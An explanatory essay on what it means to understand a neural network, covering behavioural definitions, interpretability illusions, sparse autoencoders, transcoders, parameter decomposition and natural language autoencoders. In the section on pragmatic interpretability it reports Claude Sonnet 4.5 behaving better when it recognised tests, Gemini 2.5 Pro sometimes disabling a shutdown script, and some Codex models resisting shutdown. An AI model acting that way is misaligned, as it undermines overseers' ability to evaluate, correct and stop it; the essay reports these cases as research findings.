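Suppose the rule matches the model on 99% of adults but only 50% of children. It matches the model on about 98% of patients at a hospital where 2% are children, and on 50% at a children's hospital, although neither the rule nor the model has changed. The claim that a rule reproduces the model's behaviour is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which patients it covers.

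The purpose of the description usually determines which inputs it needs to cover. A hospital can ignore an input that describes a two-kilogram adult, because no such patient exists. If the purpose is to protect a model against attackers, the description needs to cover strange inputs too, because attackers look for inputs the developers did not expect.

### Agreement on every input

The strictest version of the behavioural definition comes from *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, which calls a model interpretable to a user if her own reasoning leads to the model's answer on every input, a property it names inference equivariance. The definition involves the model *m*, the user's reasoning *h*, and a translation *τ* from the model's variables into her words. There are two routes from an input to an answer that she can read. She can run the model and translate its answer, or she can translate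 the input and work out the answer herself. A diagram of the two routes "commutes" if they always end in the same place:

*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)) for every input *x*.

In the paper's example, a model receives two numbers about a picture of a digit. The first is 1 if the digit is a one, and the second is 1 if it is red. For a black zero, the input is (0, 0) and the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". The user translates the input as "not a one, not red" and, knowing that the digit is a zero, also concludes that it is even. The model's translated output and the user's conclusion also agree for a red zero and a black one. The example omits the fourth possible input, a red one, so a model that called it even would still pass all three checks.

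The paper requires the translation to be sound, meaning that a word and its translation apply to the same objects, as "red" and the Latin *rubrum* do. Without this requirement, a translation could turn every input and every output into the words "a number", and the two routes would always agree but the user would learn nothing. If the routes agree on only some inputs, the paper calls the model partially interpretable.

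Checking every input is possible for the modular-addition network but for few others. A picture of 10 × 10 pixels, each black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. The paper says that the number of possible pictures exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is wrong if there are about 10⁸⁰ atoms, the usual estimate, but a grid of 17 × 17 pixels would have more possible pictures than that.

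The paper proves that a user can avoid the full check only if a smaller set of concepts contains everything in the input that bears on the answer. If *Y* is the answer, *X*ⱼ any other feature of the input and *C*₁, …, *C*ₖ the concepts, the condition is

*I*(*Y*; *X*ⱼ | *C*₁, …, *C*ₖ) = 0,

which means that once she knows the concepts, no pixel tells her anything more about the answer. With five yes-or-no concepts, she has 32 combinations to check instead of 10³⁰ pictures.

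Those 32 checks cover the step from concepts to answer, but not the step from pixels to concepts. That the model recognises redness correctly still has to be established for every picture. The paper also relies on the manifold hypothesis, the common assumption that real data vary in far fewer ways than their raw features would allow. Most of the 10³⁰ pictures look like static, so an assumption about real data gives little reason to trust the concepts on them. In practice, the user is back to covering realistic inputs rather than all possible ones. The compact proofs in the previous section do cover every input without checking each one, but so far only for very small networks.

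### Descriptions that fit familiar data

Even realistic inputs vary enough that a description that fits some of them can mislead about others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this for a common practice at the time, simplifying a network's activations before interpreting them, by checking whether the simplified versions behaved like the originals on unfamiliar data.

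The models were small two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 strings of brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict the type of each closing bracket, which required finding the most recent bracket still open. They were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

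A transformer uses attention to find the relevant earlier position. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position, compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier position, and takes most information from the positions that match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in the second layer, which locates the open bracket. One method kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries varied most. Another grouped similar keys and queries and replaced each with its group's average. A third made the model attend only to the best match. Each simplified model still worked, so they could compare its predictions with the original's.

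With only four directions left, the simplified model agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for familiar patterns, but diverged considerably on new patterns, which the original still handled almost perfectly. Even with eight directions, the simplified model did badly at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded, so someone who relied on it would have expected failures that did not happen. The single-match version was faithful on every test except deeper nesting, where it slightly outperformed the original and so made the original look more capable than it was.

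Friedman and colleagues found that the few directions they kept captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That may be enough to identify the right bracket in easy strings, but more deeply nested strings require finer distinctions. A method that keeps whatever varies most in familiar data can easily discard details that matter on other inputs.

They repeated the experiment with four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on these predictions to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. Deeper nesting produced no visible gap in Java, although it had with the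 bracket strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket. It would have been hard to predict which kinds of unfamiliar input would make the simplified models differ from the originals.

These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, but later work on larger models has had similar problems. Much of it uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Connor Kissane and colleagues on a feature linked to refusing requests. The feature came from activations on chat conversations, and it failed to carry over when the same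 model processed ordinary web text.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that a related prediction turned out to be mostly false. The company's interpretability team had expected classifiers built from a few of these features to work better on new kinds of data than ordinary classifiers of activations, because people could interpret them.

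A description can fit all the familiar data and still be wrong, as an invented example from Lee and colleagues shows. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires a gender, and chooses the masculine *el doctor*. Suppose every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine choice. She could describe it as detecting doctors, which would make the model biased, or as detecting men, which would not. Both descriptions fit every training sentence. To tell them apart, she would have to think of including a sentence about a female doctor or a male baker.

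### Whether knowing the mechanism extends the range

Many researchers conclude from such cases that only knowledge of mechanism justifies predictions in new settings. A score on old inputs supports predictions about new ones only if there is some reason to think that whatever produced the old outputs will also produce the new ones, and knowing the mechanism provides such a reason. Kästner and Crook argue for mechanism on the same grounds. Lee and colleagues imagine researchers who have never heard of gender bias in translation. If these researchers found that a translation model's internal representations of profession and gender were entangled, they could predict its errors about female doctors before anyone had tested for them.

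But researchers usually establish mechanisms on finite samples too. Friedman and colleagues simplified a network's internal parts, and their simplifications still failed on new data. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from when GPT-4 was the leading model, one participant cited a "French neuron", which becomes active on French text, as evidence that language models have real structure. Another replied that the neuron might do something inexplicable that happens only in French. The first agreed that its role was probably more complicated, and added that his team had studied it only on records of the European Parliament.

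The same participant thought the best account of a component across a model's full range of text was of an attention head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to repeat certain words. That account explained 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version explained 30–40%. Neither figure describes what the head does in the remaining cases.

The argument from mechanism is stronger when an account comes from the weights, because a conclusion that follows from the weights alone, as in the compact proofs, holds even for inputs that nobody has examined. Most findings about large models are drawn from activations and, strictly speaking, hold only for the inputs that produced those activations, though interventions at least test more than the naturally occurring cases. Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods on their ability to predict new failures, and they rate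 none higher than "maybe".

A high average score doesn't show that an explanation covers rare triggers, because a random sample of prompts can easily miss them. In the dialogue, one speaker made a similar argument about capability. Most of a language model's measured performance comes from things that weak models can also do, such as basic grammar. He estimated that an explanation which recovered less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and might therefore leave out whatever made GPT-4 potentially dangerous. His opponent found this compelling, but thought the important differences were in a few crucial cases where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails. If so, an explanation with a modest average score could still cover the cases that matter, but someone would have to choose those cases and test them separately.

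### Usefulness as a rival definition

Some researchers think that purpose should determine more than which inputs an explanation covers. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone achieve a goal, and they consider understanding for its own sake a distraction. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people who complain about black boxes usually have another goal, and that interpretability is one possible way to reach it. If they treat interpretability as the problem, they overlook solutions that don't involve interpretation.

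Stephen Casper quotes her in *EIS II* (2023), one of a series of posts on interpretability from an engineer's point of view, and illustrates the argument with a parable. In 2015 users found that a Google image service often labelled black people as gorillas. Casper imagines Alice, an expert who traces the error to certain neurons and weights and supports her account with five types of evidence. Another researcher edits the model based on her account, and it begins to label many gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few black people. He suggests retraining on more representative data, which mostly solves the problem.

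The parable illustrates the point well, but Casper made up both outcomes. A commenter pointed out that Google actually solved the problem, at least as of 2018, by no longer labelling anything as a gorilla. The parable shows that someone can repair a model without understanding its mechanism, but it doesn't show how often that is the better approach.

Casper treats interpretability tools as interchangeable with any other way of learning about a model. He accepts both "It handles 85% of the data correctly" and "this circuit is responsible for that behaviour" as insights if they help. An earlier draft of his defined an interpretability tool as any method that helps someone better predict or describe something new about a system, which is close to the behavioural definition. He then stopped caring about definitions because he thought the word had no fundamental importance to an engineer. Another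 commenter compared mechanistic research to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise. Judging both kinds of car by the same standard from the start might have ended the development of electric cars, the better technology.

A more formal version of the case for usefulness comes from Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call interpretability research actionable if it produces insights that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An action, in their sense, is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. They grade research along two dimensions:

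- Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action. "Could inform safety work" ranks low, and a procedure with implementation details ranks high.
- Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. An untested proposal ranks low, and a systematic test with measured benefits ranks high.

An early account of how certain transformer layers store information ranks low on both dimensions because it included no recommended action. Researchers later used it to develop methods for editing particular facts in a model, and those methods rank high on both. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research can become useful in this way and do not want to exclude it. They object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, and argue that researchers who use a model's internals to change its behaviour should also try prompting and further training, which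 often work better.

Their best argument is that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model itself rather than an artefact of the analysis. Their approach also recognises the value of partial knowledge. Induction heads explain little of what a model does with most text, yet Orgad and colleagues credit them with influencing the design of Mamba, a later type of network.

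Orgad and colleagues propose a way to evaluate research, not a definition of understanding. Usefulness would be a poor definition, because Bob succeeds without understanding the model, and the account of the modular-addition network would still explain how the network works if nobody had ever found a use for the account. But a stated use can specify which inputs the description must cover, which the behavioural definition leaves open. A doctor who needs to know when to overrule a model needs an explanation that covers the patients she sees. An auditor looking for hidden triggers needs one that covers inputs nobody has thought of, and Orgad and colleagues doubt that testing the model from the outside could ever be enough.

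### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

In December 2025, the dispute over usefulness became a dispute over research strategy. Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular-addition study, explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), that his team at Google DeepMind no longer aimed to reverse-engineer large networks almost completely. The team now chooses tasks that resemble the safety problems it expects with future systems, tries the simplest methods first, and judges progress by results on those tasks.

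The Google DeepMind team's leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. The researchers compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with awareness of being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind stresses that the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and that sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better. It also admits that subtracting the direction might have caused some of the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it, though it doubts this.

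In another case the team worked only with the model's prompts and outputs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it was told it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model complied every time. Google DeepMind concludes from cases like this that working with a model's internals is not inherently more rigorous than working with its outputs. The explanation did not transfer perfectly to other models, since Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

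Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the goal of fully understanding networks. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a software fault by printing out a few values at a time, where each experiment yields a little information and the resulting picture may be misleading. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the running program directly, often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works has some idea of which changes will break it, rather than finding out when it fails. The worry about unforeseen failure applies to subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5.

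As evidence of progress, Gao compares a circuit from 2022 with his team's recent ones. A circuit is an account of the components that carry out one simple task. The 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while the recent circuits explain tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because his team trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing model. Gao acknowledges this but expects the technique to extend to existing models. He also says that every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised.

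Google DeepMind had already explained why it doubted that such progress would reach large models. Sparse autoencoders leave substantial errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. A commenter on Gao's post added an objection in principle, that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could overturn the answer. The commenter saw little difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one if a well-supported answer is enough.

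A later forum post criticising the pragmatic programme, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler ones on practical tasks, the research that survives will be whatever performs best on those tasks, whether or not it produced any understanding. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

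The two programmes agree more on what counts as evidence than on what to study. Google DeepMind says that a researcher who claims to understand something should predict the result of an experiment, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. Gao wants to replace a model's activations with values predicted from an explanation and check that the model performs as well as before. Both programmes test predictions, and they differ mainly in how much of the model an explanation should eventually cover. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether full coverage might fail because researchers could find a valid explanation for each small region of the possible inputs but no single explanation for them all. A list of regional explanations could still reproduce the model's behaviour, but it might be very long, and a reader with an unfamiliar input would first have to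 work out which explanation applied.

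## Rebuilding the model: hand-written circuits and replacement models

Gao's test requires an explanation to supply activations good enough for a model to keep working. This implies a version of the behavioural definition in which a person understands part of a network if she can build a substitute that does the same job in its place. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Chris Olah on OpenAI's interpretability team, gave a working definition in an online discussion of Olah's ideas. He wrote that an interpretable network is one that can act as a drop-in replacement for the original with no effect on final accuracy.

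Olah hoped to translate networks into code that people can read, even if the code was as long as the core of an operating system. Someone in the discussion asked whether a faithful translation had to give exactly the same outputs. Goh replied that rounding in computer arithmetic makes this nearly impossible, and that outputs should be "effectively identical". He allowed rounding weights and deleting those that make no difference to accuracy, but said the team was not interested in interpretable approximations.

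Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two models behave the same way. Two image classifiers can each be 90% accurate but make entirely different mistakes, and so disagree on 20% of images. The smaller the part a substitute replaces, the more closely it has to follow the original's steps. The rule `(a+b)%113` could replace the whole modular-addition network but not a single layer, because the layers after it work on angles and could not use a finished answer.

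### Curve detectors written by hand

The best-known early attempt used InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a family of neurons in this network that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For the last, they built a curve detector by hand, setting every weight based on their understanding of how the original neurons work.

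The hand-written circuit contained hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights, according to Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. The first neurons detect edges at various angles. Later ones combine edges into lines and slight curves, and the last combine those into full curves, with positive weights wherever a shorter piece lies along the curve. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but most of them repeat one pattern at different rotations, so a person has far less to understand than 50,000 separate weights.

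Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, showed synthetic curves to the artificial and natural neurons and measured how strongly each responded. The artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but did not handle colours and textures as well. Some of what they lacked was already known, since Olah and colleagues had noticed that the natural neurons respond more strongly to curves with a different colour on each side, and that many of the smaller weights had no known role.

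Goh asked for a stronger result than close agreement on synthetic curves, namely unchanged accuracy for the whole network on real images. The exercise still resembles Barnett's closed-book test, because the person who set the weights did so without looking at the original network, which requires an idea of what each group of weights is for. But understanding this small part of one network took a great deal of work. According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons well, and nobody understood any non-trivial network.

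### Turning networks into programs automatically

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the work for very small networks. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. Train the smallest network it can find that performs a task perfectly.
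2. Rewrite the weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, for instance by rounding any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and label each cluster with whole numbers or bits. The network is now equivalent to a lookup table.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table, and write them out as a Python program.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the digit to output and the digit to carry. MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning two-bit labels to the clusters and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program.

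MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given example inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The 52% success rate applies only to tasks that a network had learned perfectly, because Michaud and colleagues discarded the others. They also counted a program as correct if it solved the task, which shows that the program's outputs match the network's only because the network made no mistakes.

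More recent work has extended program extraction to transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small transformers into RASP, a programming language designed around the operations that transformers perform. The first translation preserves the network's behaviour exactly, under a simplifying assumption about one type of component. Pruning then often reduces it to a short, readable program. The networks had learned formal problems such as simple algorithms, and the short programs came from those that also handled inputs longer than those in training. *Weights to Code* (2026) instead uses a type of transformer designed to make its algorithm easy to extract.

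Language models can now do some of this translation. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately translated the weights into Python without running the network. Both correctly found no connection to the bricks, which the network ignores. A program by another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the network in every game state. But Astra had set only 4% of the weights, and the network was in effect already a program. A network trained to play the same game used nearly all of its weights, so the result is weak evidence that language models could translate trained networks.

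### Substitutes built by training

Researchers who study large language models mostly train a substitute and then try to interpret it. The curve detectors worked because a person had chosen suitable weights, but a trained substitute can work before anyone understands it, so a good match alone does not show understanding.

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier are the simplest example. If *x* is an activation, the autoencoder computes

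*f* = *σ*(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ) and then *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the two stages. The first gives each feature in the dictionary a strength, using a simple function *σ* that can set strengths to zero. Each feature also has a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation *x*. The second stage multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to get *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. For example, an activation might contain 768 numbers and the dictionary 16,000 directions, of which 50 have a strength above zero for a given word. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once.

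An autoencoder describes the information present at one point in a network, but not how the next layer uses it. A transcoder has the same structure, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. Transcoders imitate multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each position of the text separately. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders.

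*Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic's interpretability team, replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features contribute directly to the outputs of several layers. The team calls the result a replacement model. For a given prompt, researchers can then trace which features influence which others and draw these influences as a graph.

### How much performance survives

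To test a substitute, researchers run the model on new text three times: unchanged, with the substitute's output in place of the original part's, and with that output set to zero. Each time they measure the cross-entropy loss. This is the average negative log-likelihood used to score Centaur, applied to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Lower is better. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, defines the share of performance recovered as

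share recovered = (*L*_zero − *L*_substitute) / (*L*_zero − *L*_original).

A score of 1 means the substitute does no damage, and 0 means it is no better than deleting the part. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the score can fall below zero if the substitute is worse than deleting the part.

The formula makes most substitutes look better than they are, because deleting a whole layer's output often increases the loss greatly. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 10.0 with the part deleted and 3.2 with the substitute. The share recovered is 6.8/7, or 97%, but a rise of 0.2 can be as large as the gap in loss between one generation of models and the next.

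*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the rise in loss itself. The last column of the table below converts that rise into the typical fall in the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

| Model | Original loss | Rise with autoencoder | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 10% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 21% |
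| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8% |

With the autoencoder in place, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than that of an unaltered model from the same family about a fifth of its size. A variant that handled the activations' main direction of variation separately reduced the rise in loss by 44% for Qwen but only 11% for Pythia-6.9B. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) attribute such increases to methods that keep only a few neurons active, and propose choosing among whole layers instead.

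Another measure is how much training the damage undoes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) finds the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss as the altered model, and reports the share of the training computation used by then. Loss falls more and more slowly as training goes on, so a small increase in the final loss can undo a large share of the computation. The paper reports that, by this measure, an autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced one layer of GPT-4 in 2024 recovered 10%. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Bushnaq guessed that most autoencoders would recover between 1% and 10%, or less.

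He also pointed out that using the network's own neurons as the dictionary gives perfect reconstruction. Like the file of weights, that description is exact but explains nothing. *SAEBench* therefore treats the balance between accuracy and sparsity as a necessary but insufficient test of an autoencoder.

### The same outputs by a different route

A substitute that reproduces a model's outputs on the tested inputs shows that its kind of computation is enough to produce them, but not that the model performs that computation. A description is mechanistically faithful if the steps it describes match the steps the model takes. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a clear example of how a transcoder can be unfaithful in this sense, though Olah presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

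The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, so −0.4 becomes 0.4. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

One neuron handles the positive case for each number and another the negative case. Olah trained transcoders on random lists and found that they learned almost exactly these neurons. He then made one particular list appear again and again in the training data. This list, *p*, begins with three ones and continues with zeros. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

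*p* × ReLU(*λ* *p*·*x* − *b*),

where *p*·*x* is the sum of the first three numbers in the input, and *λ* and *b* are constants set by training.

If *λ* = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, an input of *p* gives a sum of 3, the ReLU gives 1, and the feature correctly outputs *p*. When the first three numbers add up to 2 or less, the feature is inactive. The transcoder has in effect stored one case, although the original network treats *p* like any other list. This happens because training penalises active features, and the stored case needs one feature where the general method needs three. Olah found that stored cases became more common as he increased the repetition and the penalty, and that both were necessary. They appeared even when *p* made up only 5% of the data.

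The two methods give different outputs when the input changes slightly. If the first number in *p* rises from 1 to 1.1, the original network raises only the first output to 1.1. The stored-case feature raises the first three outputs to 1.1, because it responds only to the sum of the corresponding inputs.

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare these responses during training. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two tables, summed over all their entries:

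‖*J*_original − *J*_transcoder‖².

The full tables would take too much computation for a large model, so he nudged the input in random directions and compared how the two outputs responded, which gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the stored case, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

Olah himself points out two weaknesses in this remedy. A transcoder can learn features that are barely active, and so add little to the penalty, but have large weights that produce the right Jacobian. A perfect match may also be undesirable. Networks seem to pack more features into a layer than it has neurons, and this leaves small side effects in the Jacobian that a good explanation should omit.

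Olah's remedy is still a behavioural test. Like the tampered barometers, it adds inputs, in this case ones very close to those in the data. Olah knew which list he had repeated in the toy model, but nobody knows all the cases that a transcoder might store for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, so the comparison has to cover everything.

Replacing one layer at a time limits how much a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the network's, because the transcoder has to reproduce the network's true state after each layer. Olah notes that two sorting algorithms whose memory matched after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this limit because one feature can contribute to several layers at once. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may first work out Texas and then Austin, but a cross-layer feature could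 go straight from Dallas to Austin. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but turned a circuit of several successive steps into a sum of single steps.

Similar doubts apply to circuits made by deleting parts of a network. Gao's team finds its small circuits by training networks in which most weights are zero and then pruning whatever a task does not need. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reports that pruning also achieved a low loss on a nonsense task, which the original network had no reason to have a mechanism for. Pruning can evidently build a circuit from parts that served other purposes. In other cases, a component played a different role in the pruned network than in the original.

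### Decomposing the weights themselves

A transcoder has its own neurons, so it can store a case that the original never stored. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing up the original's weights and keeping its ReLUs or equivalent functions. Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. One piece of its weights does the doubling, another does the tripling, and the two add up to the layer's full weights. For the input (5, 0), the tripling piece contributes nothing, so removing it doesn't change the output.

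*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this type, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into pieces. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the pieces must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for each input, and each piece should be simple. The simplicity requirement prevents the whole network from counting as one piece. For each input, attribution-based parameter decomposition estimated which pieces mattered most, ran the network with only those, and trained them so that the network still gave its original output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* instead trained a second network to predict which pieces were needed for each input, and tested the predictions by weakening the other pieces at random.

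Bushnaq and colleagues made the test stricter by requiring that unneeded pieces can be removed, alone or in any combination, without changing the result. If one piece adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so both count as needed. Checking every combination would take far too long, so their method, VPD, also searches during training for the most damaging combination of removals and adjusts the pieces to withstand it.

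VPD divided the weight matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into about 10,000 working pieces. An average of 205 were needed at each position in a text. The original model's loss was 2.71.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every piece with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
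| Only pieces with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Even with all the pieces in use, the loss is slightly higher, because the pieces do not quite add up to the original weights. VPD assigns the difference to a leftover piece, which these figures exclude. Adding the leftover piece back makes the sum exact by definition, so an exact sum is no evidence that the division is right. That evidence has to come from how few pieces each input needs and how well the model works without the rest.

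On that second point the results are mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original's, on a scale where 0 means no change. The figure was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 25.3 after 160 steps, by which point the output had little in common with the original's. They argue that complete resistance would not be desirable, but this leaves open how long a search the pieces should withstand. Like the choice of inputs in the behavioural definition, the choice of search length can change the result, since a decomposition can pass a short search and fail a longer one.

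VPD lost less performance than transcoders trained in their usual way, for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods for the same objective, although VPD still did better on objectives it had not been trained for. VPD also relies on its second network to predict which pieces matter for an input. To know in advance which 205 pieces would matter, a reader would have to run that network or understand it too.

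Working with the original weights can help an engineer identify which ones to change. A transcoder's features may suggest what a layer does, but they do not specify those weights. In a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues used their account of the pieces to rewrite by hand the part of the model's algorithm involved in predicting emotions, and the model changed as they had predicted.

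## Reconstructing internal states from words

A transcoder can imitate part of a network before anyone has worked out what its features mean. Some researchers have tried to avoid that step by using ordinary language. One program describes an internal state in words, another tries to recover the state from the words alone, and researchers score the description by how close the recovered state is to the original. In the behavioural schema, the description is prose, and the reader is a program that has to reconstruct the network's internal state instead of its outputs.

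### Labels for single neurons

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated an early version of this test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using neurons from GPT-2. One language model wrote a short label for a neuron. A second model read the label and predicted how active the neuron would be on each word of a text. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation.

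Suppose a neuron's activity on the five words "Call me Monday or Friday" is 0, 0, 9, 0 and 6. A reader given the label "days of the week" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is 0.97, so the label gets a high score. But a reader given the label "capitalised words in mid-sentence" would make the same predictions. The neuron's activity on text typed without capitals would show which label is right, but the two labels will score equally on a test that contains no such text.

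Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the OpenAI team recognised that a label's score cannot distinguish a label that captures what a neuron does from one that captures something correlated with it. A label that scores well may therefore fail when the data change.

Huang and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* by using causal tests, which check whether a neuron affects the model in the way its label implies. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, summarises the outcome as high error and little efficacy. A label can therefore predict when a neuron is active and still describe its effect on the model poorly.

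### From an activation to text and back

A neuron's label has to fit every text on which the neuron is active. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that instead describes a whole activation from one position in one text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of English. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

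An NLA works and learns as follows:

1. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under study, receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder in it. The activation goes in where the numbers for an ordinary word would, and the verbaliser writes four or five short passages describing it.
2. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads those passages and nothing else about the original text. A simple learned formula turns its final internal state into a guess at the activation.
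3. Unmodified copies produce nonsense, because the verbaliser has never encountered an activation where it expects a word. The researchers therefore give both copies a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and summarises what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
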